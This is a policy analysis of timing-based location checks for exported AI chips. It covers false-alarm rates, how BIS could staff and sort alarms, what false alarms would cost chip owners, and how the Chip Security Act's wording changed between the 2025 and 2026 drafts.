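The request would bring BIS to 1,077 positions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the new posts include 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to make technical judgements about products.

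A budget request does not guarantee funding, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin pointed out in *More Guards, No Guides*. The year before, the administration asked for $303 million for BIS, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and the agency received about three quarters of that. It had 12 export control officers abroad at the time and wanted 30. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close the gap between BIS's duties and its resources, and they also blame outdated technology.

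Hiring takes time as well. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2025 that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions to 585 over the 11 years to fiscal 2024, and that it had no long-term workforce plan. Under the 2027 request, BIS would have almost 500 more positions than in 2024.

Officers abroad carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls these checks a critical element of its work. BIS's annual reports from the early 2020s list around a thousand or more checks a year, covering every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to chemicals. A timing scheme that produced a thousand alarms a year, each needing a visit, would take up roughly the whole programme.

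Investigating an alarm, such as by asking a data centre in Johor about its internet provider, also takes agents' time away from cases that matter more. Kessler's testimony lists, for example, a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence over chip-design software.

Other parts of the agency have slowed down too. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She partly blamed the loss of about 20% of the staff at the Department of Commerce, though that figure is for the whole department, not BIS. Licensing staff don't investigate smuggling, but if BIS needs two months to process a routine application, it may not clear a routine alarm much faster.

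### How many alarms would be real?

Most alarms could be false even if the check rarely makes a mistake, because honest chips far outnumber diverted ones. Three rates determine the share of alarms that are real:

- the diversion rate, meaning the share of chips that smugglers have diverted
- the detection rate, meaning the share of diverted chips that raise an alarm
- the false-failure rate, meaning the share of honest chips that raise an alarm

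Suppose the check covers 100,000 chips, of which 1% are diverted, and it detects 80% of those. That gives 800 real alarms. If 1% of the 99,000 honest chips also fail, they add 990 false alarms, so fewer than half of the alarms are real:

800 ÷ (800 + 990) ≈ 45%

The table repeats this for other rates, always with 80% detection. The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three for AI chips.

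| Chips diverted | False-failure rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Alarms to investigate for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% | 13.5 |

The share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the ratio of the diversion rate to the false-failure rate. When the two rates are equal, a little under half of the alarms are real. When false failures are ten times as common as diversion, investigators have to check an average of 13 or 14 alarms to find one diverted chip.

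Reducing false failures would help more than improving detection. In the second row, raising detection from 80% to 100% would lift the share of real alarms from 45% to 50%, while halving the false-failure rate would lift it to 62%. If BIS could fund only one improvement, it should probably choose extra landmarks near honest sites.

The table also covers only one round of checks. If the agency repeated the round every month, it would soon find the diverted chips, but honest ones would keep failing. Over a year, the second row would produce about 11,900 false alarms and at most 1,000 real ones, so at most 8% of alarms would be real, compared with 45% in a single round. A false-failure rate therefore needs a time period, since 1% a year is a much stricter standard than 1% a month.

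### What the smuggling estimates imply

The only evidence on the diversion rate comes from estimates of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. To turn that into a rate, the agency would need the number of such chips sold outside China in those years, but Nvidia does not publish its unit sales. The rate would be 9% if the total was 5 million and about 2% if it was 20 million. Either rate would make the 1% in the table look low, at least for newly sold chips.

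The estimate is uncertain because it builds on the cases that investigators and journalists have uncovered. Feldgoise of CSET, who counts more than ten known schemes, told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. Suppose the known cases amount to 0.5% of all chips. The true diversion rate would be 1% if 50% of smuggling is hidden and 5% if 90% is. With a 1% false-failure rate, 45% of alarms would be real in the first case and 81% in the second.

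A single diversion rate is also misleading, because smugglers usually divert chips before anyone installs them. According to Transformer, a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China. Diversion should therefore be much more common among chips that have never answered a landmark than among chips that answered every day for a year and then stopped.

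Suppose smugglers divert 5% of newly sold chips and 80% of those fail to report by the agency's deadline, while 10% of honest chips miss it because they are still in boxes. Out of 100,000 new chips, 4,000 would raise real alarms and 9,500 would raise false ones, so about 30% of the alarms would be real. For chips already running at an approved site, the last row of the table is probably a better guide, and only 7% of the alarms would be real. Alarms about new chips would also be quicker to clear, since an honest owner can open a box and switch on a sample.

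This suggests sorting alarms into two queues with different rules. A shipment whose chips have never reported deserves attention soon after its deadline, especially if a little-known reseller handled it. When a working site stops reporting, the agency can usually wait until the grace period ends.

The diversion rate would also change once the checks began. CSET expects them to make smuggling more expensive and deter some of it, though Feldgoise considers the size of the effect unknowable. If smugglers gave up, there would be fewer real alarms, but broken cables would still cause false ones, so the share of alarms that were real would fall. A manager who judged the scheme by that share would think it was getting worse when it was working. The share would also fall if smugglers had found a way around the check, so BIS would need other evidence, such as the price of smuggled chips in China,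 to tell which had happened.

### Are timing checks worth the money?

In October 2026 the CSET team compared the costs of timing checks and physical inspections, the two methods that met all its criteria. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario. CSET concluded that the best approach would probably be a timing system with a few physical inspections. Feldgoise thinks inspections are most useful for following up on suspicious results.

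The ten million scenarios all come from one model run with different inputs. The conclusion holds across the range of costs and smuggling rates that the team tried, but that doesn't show that the model itself is right.

The result also depends on which costs the team counted. False alarms affect the number of diverted chips detected per dollar only if the costs include the staff who investigate. Otherwise, a cheap network could look efficient while creating more work for investigators. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), by a critic of the Chip Security Act, reports that CSET's analysis allows for anything from 39 to 500 landmarks. In the test by Sheng and colleagues, honest devices failed more often with fewer landmarks, so a network of 39 would almost certainly leave more honest chips unconfirmed than one of 500.

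R Street Institute's article also notes that CSET acknowledges that connectivity could be lost, and that some controlled chips lack the secure hardware needed to prove their identity. BIS would have to leave these chips out of the scheme, because they would fail every check and their owners could do nothing about it.

A harder problem is that CSET expects location checks to help mainly by producing new leads, and BIS already has more leads than it can follow. New ones help only if they are better than those agents have now. An alarm with a 7% chance of being real is probably worse than a tip from a former employee, while one with an 89% chance is probably better than most tips. This is an argument for a longer grace period, which would mean fewer alarms, particularly in the first years.

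### From a repeat test to a site visit

Avellar and Grunewald propose using the methods in layers. Timing checks would run continuously, occasional video inspections would corroborate them, and inspectors would visit only high-risk exports or sites where something looked wrong. Each layer costs more than the one before, so the agency should use it on fewer cases.

The last row of the earlier table, with 1,079 alarms of which 80 were real, shows how much officer time this could save. If each alarm concerns a separate site, a visit takes ten working days including travel and preparation, and an officer works 220 days a year, visiting every site would take 49 officers, almost twice as many as BIS has abroad.

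Now suppose the agency follows up in four stages. These clearance rates are guesses:

1. Software repeats the check over several days, which clears 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones.
2. Staff ask the owner and the internet providers what has changed, and compare the answers with shipping and repair records. This takes two days per case. It clears 70% of the remaining false alarms, but forged papers also clear 5% of the real ones.
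3. An auditor directs a video walkthrough, which takes three days. It clears 80% of the remaining false alarms and, because someone can stage a video, 10% of the real ones.
4. Inspectors visit whatever is left.

| Stage | Cases that reach it | Real cases among them | Staff days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | 1,079 | 80 | Almost none |
| Questions and records | 180 | 80 | 360 |
| Video walkthrough | 106 | 76 | 318 |
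| Visit | 74 | 68 | 740 |

The work falls from 10,790 days to about 1,420, enough to occupy six and a half officers. Most of the saving comes from the repeat test, which uses almost no resources. The tradeoff is that the agency misses 12 of the 80 real cases.

The video stage is not worth the effort in this example. Without it, inspectors would visit all 106 sites, which would take 1,060 days, about as long as the 318 days of video and 740 days of visits together. They would also find 76 real cases instead of 68. About 70% of the cases that reach this stage are real, so video clears too few false alarms to save time. CSET also considers video inspections not secure enough. Video would be more useful for sites that inspectors can't reach within weeks, or earlier in the process, when most cases are still false.

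Alarms from contradicted results should skip the early stages. Slow networks can't cause these results, so there is no reason to wait a week for the network to recover. The agency should first check its own records of the landmark's position and clock, which takes about an hour, and then send the case to an investigator.

Asking questions also warns a smuggler that a visit may follow, so BIS would do better to visit first when it already has another reason for suspicion.

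The number of chips also matters when an agency decides which alarms to investigate first. Diverted shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, Erich Grunewald told Transformer. If a real alarm means that all the chips it covers are missing, an alarm covering 10,000 chips with a 7% chance of being real represents 700 missing chips on average, while one covering eight chips with an 89% chance represents about seven. An agency that ranked alarms by likelihood alone would spend its time on small cases.

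### Who does the first sorting?

BIS would not have to do all this work itself. Under the Chip Security Act, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes it, companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia, for example, could run the repeat tests and ask the first questions, leaving BIS to handle only the remaining alarms. In the staged example, that would cut BIS's caseload from 1,079 to 106.

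A manufacturer is well placed to sort alarms because it can see many customers' chips at once and would recognise a shared fault. But it also has a commercial interest in believing its customers. BIS could test the sorting by investigating a random sample of the alarms the manufacturer had cleared.

Joseph Hoefer, who opposes the bill, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that legitimate firms would spend time and money "reporting false positives". This objection is fair if firms must report every unconfirmed chip. It is weaker if they can settle most cases themselves, although they would still spend time on the initial sorting.

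Independent auditors are another option. Avellar and Grunewald think the most practical methods rely on private companies working alongside BIS, and suggest that BIS could accredit outside firms to inspect sites and review documents. No such accreditation system exists yet, so auditors could not take on any work in a scheme's first months.

### When staff stop responding to alarms

Electronic ankle monitors, which courts and parole agencies use to track offenders, show what happens when an agency receives more alarms than it can check. In 2013 the Associated Press asked agencies across the United States how many alerts their devices produced. The 21 agencies that answered logged 256,408 alerts in one month for 26,343 people, nearly ten each. Many had trivial causes, such as a flat battery or a lost satellite signal, and officers struggled to pick out the few that mattered.

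Some alarms did matter. In Colorado in March 2013, a parolee's ankle monitor reported tampering. The authorities had still not issued an arrest warrant five days later, when the parolee is thought to have killed the head of the state's prison system. The device had worked as designed, but the authorities did not respond quickly.

Staff can also learn to ignore one particular alarm. Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* describes a case in Roseville, where police cameras read licence plates and checked them against a list of wanted vehicles. Department policy required officers to verify each alert, but a dispatch supervisor admitted that staff had seen one false match so often that they had memorised it and no longer escalated it.

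A chip scheme could easily produce the equivalent. A site with a poor connection might fail every other week, and after ten harmless explanations staff would probably stop reading its alarms. Anyone who then moved chips out of that building would have a good chance of going unnoticed. Such a site needs a closer landmark or a different kind of check, such as regular audits, because telling staff to ignore its alarms would leave it permanently unchecked.

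BIS can wait several days for a false alarm to clear, because a smuggled chip does its harm over months or years. Ankle monitor alarms are more urgent, since an offender can commit a crime within minutes of removing the monitor and a delay of even a day can be disastrous.

### Deciding on the number of false alarms first

The IAEA had to solve a similar problem for nuclear material. A plant that processes plutonium keeps accounts of how much it receives, sends out and has in stock. The accounts never balance exactly because every measurement has some error, so an honest plant will sometimes appear to have lost plutonium. Inspectors need a threshold above which a shortfall requires an explanation.

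The IAEA first chooses an acceptable probability of a false alarm, then sets the alarm threshold based on that probability and the size of the measurement errors. According to its *Safeguards Glossary*, it usually chooses a probability of 5% or less, to limit the number of false findings that inspectors have to pursue.

If a plutonium plant's accounts have a standard error of 2 kg, they will show a shortfall of more than 3.3 kg only 5% of the time when nothing is missing. Setting the alarm threshold at 3.3 kg therefore gives a 5% false alarm rate. If someone removes 8 kg, the amount of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a nuclear weapon, the shortfall will exceed the threshold 99% of the time. With a standard error of 4 kg, keeping the same false alarm rate raises the threshold to 6.6 kg, and the same theft is detected only 64% of the time. Better instruments thus detect more thefts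 without adding false alarms, and a closer landmark has the same effect in timing checks.

BIS could decide how many false alarms to accept in the same way, but it should set a number per year rather than a probability per check. With 500 sites, a 5% false alarm rate would produce 25 false alarms a year if it applied annually, but over 9,000 if it applied to each daily check.

Suppose BIS decides it can investigate 100 false alarms a year from 500 sites. In the previous section's example, where half of all failures continued the next day, a three-day grace period produced 228 alarms a year. Each extra day halves that number, so four days would give 114 and five days would give 57. With five days, BIS could handle 43 more alarms, enough for two cable faults that each affected 20 sites. BIS would therefore choose a five-day grace period, and could adjust it after a year of real records.

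Network failures are harder to predict than the measurement errors in nuclear accounting. The IAEA can study the pattern of those errors in advance, but a formula based on an ordinary year would not predict rare network failures such as the Red Sea cable cuts. BIS could meet its target for nine years and miss it by hundreds of alarms in the tenth, unless it paused the grace period for the affected sites.

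Even a well-chosen rule would produce mostly false alarms at these sites. If smugglers had taken chips from 5 of the 500 sites and the check detected 4 of those cases, only 4 of the 61 alarms would be real. BIS could still manage 61 alarms. At ten days each, visiting all of those sites would take fewer than three of its 25 officers abroad, with no need for videos or questionnaires. At 5,000 sites, the same rule would produce about 610 alarms, and the visits would take 28 officers, more than BIS now has overseas for all its work.

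## What would a false alarm cost a customer, and what does the law provide?

In the previous section's last example, 57 of the 61 alarms a year would concern honest sites. Their owners might lose a few hours of staff time or the income of a whole data centre, depending on how BIS, the supplier or the chips themselves respond. US law leaves most of this open. The Chip Security Act would settle part of it. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill.

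### From a repeat test to a disabled cluster

The table lists the possible consequences of a false alarm for a site with 10,000 chips, roughly from mildest to most severe. The costs are based on an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour. Actual rents depend on the chip model and the contract, and the costs rise or fall in proportion.

| Consequence | Example | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
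| Repeat test | Every chip stops for 1.16 seconds, the time a full attestation took on a server with an H200 | $10 |
| Report to BIS | An employee spends two days collecting logs and letters from internet providers | Two days' pay |
| Inspection | Inspectors test 59 chips for an hour each | $177, plus the time of the staff who escort them |
| Chips sent away for checking | 20 chips are gone for two weeks | $20,000 |
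| Delayed licence | 1,000 new chips arrive 62 days late | $4.5 million |
| Disabled chips | All 10,000 chips stop for two weeks | $10.1 million |

The first four cost little compared with the site's income of $720,000 a day. The cost rises sharply with the delayed licence, which takes 62 days, BIS's average processing time for 2025. Per chip, that delay costs more than four times as much as a two-week shutdown, although nothing at the site has stopped working. The owner might not yet have paid for the new chips, but would probably be paying for the building and the power connection.

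No law requires a failed check to delay a licence. But BIS has wide discretion over them, and an official who sees several unconfirmed checks on a company's record may well want to ask questions before approving more chips. Customers in Southeast Asia already complain about delays unrelated to false alarms. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November licensing rules had put honest customers who had already passed screening through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He could not yet say whether it would slow business.

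The supplier can also penalise a customer without waiting for BIS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia has set no start date for its separate requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A neocloud that lost its partner status because a broken cable caused a false alarm might find it harder to buy chips, and it would have to appeal to Nvidia rather than to a court.

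### What an idle cluster costs

The daily loss from a disabled cluster is the number of chips, times the hourly rent, times 24:

10,000 × $3 × 24 = $720,000

The next table applies this to four events from earlier sections, none of which disabled any AI chips. The figures show what an honest owner would have lost if chips had switched themselves off for as long as the fault lasted.

| Event | Length | Loss for 1,000 chips | Loss for 10,000 chips |
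|---|---|---|---|
| AWS failure, October 2025 | 14.5 hours | $43,500 | $435,000 |
| Windows Genuine Advantage failure, August 2007 | Nearly 20 hours | About $60,000 | About $600,000 |
| Ugandan internet shutdown, January 2026 | Four days | $288,000 | $2.9 million |
| Red Sea cable repairs, 2025 to 2026 | Five months | $10.8 million | $108 million |

Idling the chips would save little on electricity. Ten thousand H100s at full load use about 168 megawatt-hours a day, which would cost about $17,000 at $100 per megawatt-hour, or 2% of the lost rent. If only 70% of the chips had customers, the lost rent would fall to $504,000 a day. A company that uses its chips to train its own models loses time instead of rent, and may have to rent other chips to catch up.

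Shorter faults add up as well. In the earlier example where half of all failures continued the next day, a three-day grace period gave 228 false alarms a year across 500 sites, or 0.46 per site. If chips switched off when the alarm began and came back as soon as a check succeeded, each alarm would cost two days on average. A 10,000-chip site would then lose about $660,000 a year:

0.456 × 2 × $720,000 ≈ $657,000

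A five-day grace period would cut that to about $164,000. An extra landmark costs at most $25,000 a year, so it could be worth adding many more landmarks to a scheme with automatic shutdowns than to one that only sends reports.

### Should a failed check slow a chip down?

IAPS has suggested that chips might eventually slow down or switch off after failed checks, and Petrie and colleagues have proposed chips that stop unless they receive regular updates. Such measures could work even in places BIS can't inspect, such as a data centre in China. A chip that won't run there is worth little to a smuggler, and buyers who expected this would pay less for smuggled chips.

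Penalising only chips whose checks contradict their declared location would be safe for honest owners, but it would never affect a diverted chip that a smuggler keeps offline. To reach that chip, the rule must require chips to stop working when they do not respond to checks, which would also stop chips behind a broken cable and air-gapped chips in a defence ministry.

Individual chips would also stop too often if a single failure were enough. With one check a day and the 0.1% failure rate that Rajaraman and colleagues used, a permanent lock would stop 31% of honest chips within a year if failures were independent:

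1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31

Slowing a chip in a large training run can cost more than disabling it. The chips in such a run usually exchange results after every step, and all of them wait for the slowest. If one chip in 10,000 dropped to half speed, the whole run might too, which would waste up to $360,000 a day until somebody found the chip and replaced it. A dead chip is much easier to notice. Once the owner had swapped in a spare and restarted the run, the continuing cost would be one chip's rent, $72 a day.

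Attackers could also exploit a remote off-switch. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports a statement in which Nvidia argued that kill switches would give hackers a way into its chips, and that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose them, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If chips switched off whenever they lost contact with the landmarks, an attacker could disable them without breaking into any, by flooding the landmarks with traffic for longer than the grace period.

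### From the 2025 bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Vietnam Star. The original text gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a marked-up replacement text from July, extended the deadline to one year. In August, Huizenga drafted an amendment to that year's defence bill that would again have required a mechanism that "permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The requirement did not become law in 2025.

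The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In the passage Rehman quotes, the main requirement is reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable". The bill had previously required the chip's location itself.

On 28 June Huizenga's office completed an amendment that would add the Act to the next defence bill. The amendment keeps the committee's main requirement but replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" with a weaker condition. Commerce would have to require the mechanisms only as far as doing so is consistent with its own recommendations to Congress. If the department concluded that timing checks were too unreliable in some region, it could recommend audits there and require nothing else.

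It is unclear whether the House adopted this amendment. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach a vote, so this one may never have received one. Press reports on the later negotiations name the Chip Security Act without identifying whose wording it uses. In July the Senate's managers planned to include the Act in their own package of changes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

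Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle among the negotiators on 3 December by agreeing to add the Act and two other chip bills to the final package. He had not publicly supported them before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

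As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text, although Bloomberg expected it within days. Faisal describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. That fits the mechanisms permitted in the June text, but it doesn't show whether the reporting rule survived the negotiations. The June amendment is therefore the best available guide to the law, though negotiators may have changed any of the wording below.

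### When would an owner have to report?

The June 2026 wording of Huizenga's amendment lets Commerce require a report to BIS whenever security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that nobody has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. Commerce can therefore require a report without evidence of diversion, whereas the July 2025 draft required a licence holder to report credible information that something was wrong.

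| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty certain? | Yes, Commerce must impose it | No, the final rule "may include" it |
| What triggers it? | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including cases with evidence of tampering |
| Which wrong locations count? | Any place other than the one on the licence | Countries under a US arms embargo, and any others the Secretary of Commerce adds |
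| Who must report? | Licence holders | The department must ask the public before it decides |
| How soon? | Promptly | After a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism |

A few cases show that the newer duty is wider in one respect and narrower in another. The last column assumes that Commerce uses its power to require reports.

| Case | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
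| Traffic from a chip in Johor starts going through Tokyo | Probably no report, since a slow reply says little about where the chip is | Report, if the chip stays unconfirmed for longer than the time allowed |
| The owner moves a chip from Johor to Singapore without permission | Report | No report under this duty, although other export rules still apply |
| A broken chip goes back to its manufacturer | No report | Possibly a report, unless repair records count as confirmation |
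| A fast reply places a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur near Hong Kong | Report | Report |

The move to Singapore also shows why the old duty was a poor fit for timing checks. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, or one building from another, but easily accurate enough to distinguish either city from China.

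The number of honest owners who have to report would depend on several details of the June wording. It allows time to verify or repair "the chip security mechanism", which covers a faulty landmark or an expired certificate. It is less clear that it covers a cable cut, because the mechanism still works and the fault is in the network. The owner can't repair the cable, and a grace period written for software faults would run out before a ship could repair it. Commerce could solve this by adding a sentence that counts the duration of known network faults as part of the reasonable time.

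The wording also covers "any" product, so it could apply separately to every chip that breaks or sits in a warehouse, unless the department lets owners report by site and sets an allowance for chips that don't respond.

The word "mechanisms" gives honest owners a useful loophole. The amendment also counts on-site audits and company declarations as security mechanisms, and it allows combinations. An owner whose timing check has failed could therefore argue that a recent inventory confirms where the chips are, and that no report is due. Whether this argument works depends on the regulations, which might require one particular mechanism in a high-risk region.

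A timing check designed to rule out China would fail every chip that is there lawfully. The United States still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, case by case, although Faisal notes that Nvidia has stopped selling them under licence. The check would have to test these chips against the location on their licence instead. China's size may make this easier, provided somebody can run a trusted landmark there.

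### No order to install a kill switch

The amendment includes a rule that nobody may interpret it as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip work only inside approved places, so the term would cover the region locking that IAPS discussed. Deliberately slowing a chip after a failed check would also hinder how it works.

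The wording does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, but it does not ban them either, so the Secretary may still be free to require them. Under the same list, the amendment does not limit the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law, and an earlier part lets the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study. A Secretary who wanted a kill switch could cite one of those powers. Industry lawyers would have a good argument in reply, that Congress had plainly tried to keep kill switches out.

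Successive drafts have moved away from disabling chips. The July 2025 markup still proposed a study of methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included slowing them. The June 2026 text drops that study and keeps only a general instruction to examine any method that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use.

Press accounts have sometimes made the proposals sound stronger than they were. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* describes legislators proposing tracking devices that would disable chips remotely if an adversary used them. The House drafts required ways to detect diversion, but called only for studying changes to how chips work.

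### Penalties and appeals

An honest owner would not break the law by failing a timing check, but could do so by missing a reporting deadline, because Huizenga's amendment treats any violation of its rules as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law allows civil fines of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break it wilfully. A company whose chips never moved could in theory owe a large fine for reporting a cable fault late. BIS would be unlikely to seek anything near the maximum for that, but a cautious company would report early, which would add to the false alarms the agency receives.

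The amendment provides no compensation for business lost to a false alarm and sets no deadline for BIS to clear one. It also applies a section of the 2018 law that exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually rely on to challenge a federal agency in court. A company that BIS fined would be entitled to a hearing, but one whose licence application was left undecided after an unexplained alarm would have almost nothing to appeal.

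The amendment does extend the 2018 law's confidentiality rules to the new scheme, so BIS would generally have to withhold companies' reports from the public. This would make an unconfirmed check less likely to worry a data centre's own customers or lenders.

The Secretary could waive the requirements, but not to correct false alarms. To do so, the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that existing powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A customer, such as a neocloud in Johor with a bad internet provider, could not request a waiver.

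### Is the requirement feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the tracking mandates untested and potentially infeasible, while Representative Foster says Nvidia privately told him they could be done. Foster's account came from MIT Technology Review, and Newsroom America summarised it on 12 November. Because Foster is a sponsor reporting a private conversation, his account would be weak evidence on its own.

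Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. Eighteen days after that summary appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It probably would not require its own customers to use a tool that it thought could not work. The word "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, at least for Nvidia's newer chips. It may be fairer for older chips that Nvidia's attestation does not support, and for smaller chip designers with no similar software.

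The objection that the technology is "untested" is stronger. Nvidia does not seem to have published a failure rate for Fleet Intelligence, and under the bill such failures could lead to reports to a government. The timetable leaves little time to find out how often they happen. Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to finish them. The 95 days between the draft and the final rule are less time than it took to repair three of the Red Sea cables cut in 2025.

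Rehman makes the opposite complaint, that the deadlines are far too long, and wants campaigners to press Commerce to act well before they expire. Both concerns are reasonable, and Commerce could address them by starting timing checks early without penalties and requiring reports only once it had several months of failure records. The amendment would allow this because the assessment begins on the day the bill becomes law and the reporting duty is optional.

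### Will foreign buyers trust the chips?

Security critics say that any tracking mechanism gives attackers a new way in, an objection discussed earlier for isolated sites. The amendment rules out any direction to "meaningfully" weaken a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft did not include that adverb, so the newer text seems to allow small risks. The size of the risk would depend on the design. Software that only signs a random number and returns it exposes much less than a management tool that collects data from every server.

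Foreign buyers may care more about who runs a location check than about how it is designed. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", Vietnam Star reports. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China is the main target of the controls, so its opposition is weak evidence of how honest customers elsewhere would react.

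Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf have a more practical worry: the US government would hold a list of where their computers are. Huizenga's amendment would let the Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The Secretary could demand this information from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or physically guarding the chips, which might include a local security contractor at a data centre. The July 2025 draft allowed such demands only on holders of export licences and other authorizations.

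Supporters offer buyers the prospect of easier access to chips in exchange for accepting location checks. Commerce would have to report to Congress on whether chips with these mechanisms should qualify for looser export controls, and the July 2025 draft mentioned "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. A commentator quoted by Vietnam Star said companies could use Nvidia's software to prove to regulators that their chips are still in approved places. Rudometkin told Martin that his company, the seller International Computer Concepts, would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers win approval.

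Neither the looser controls nor the costs of a failed check are certain yet. The amendment requires only recommendations about loosening controls, while the costs would begin with the final rule. A buyer negotiating now would do well to put the missing protections into the purchase contract: how long chips may stay unconfirmed before the supplier tells BIS, which records count as proof that they are still in place, and a promise that no failed check will slow or disable them.
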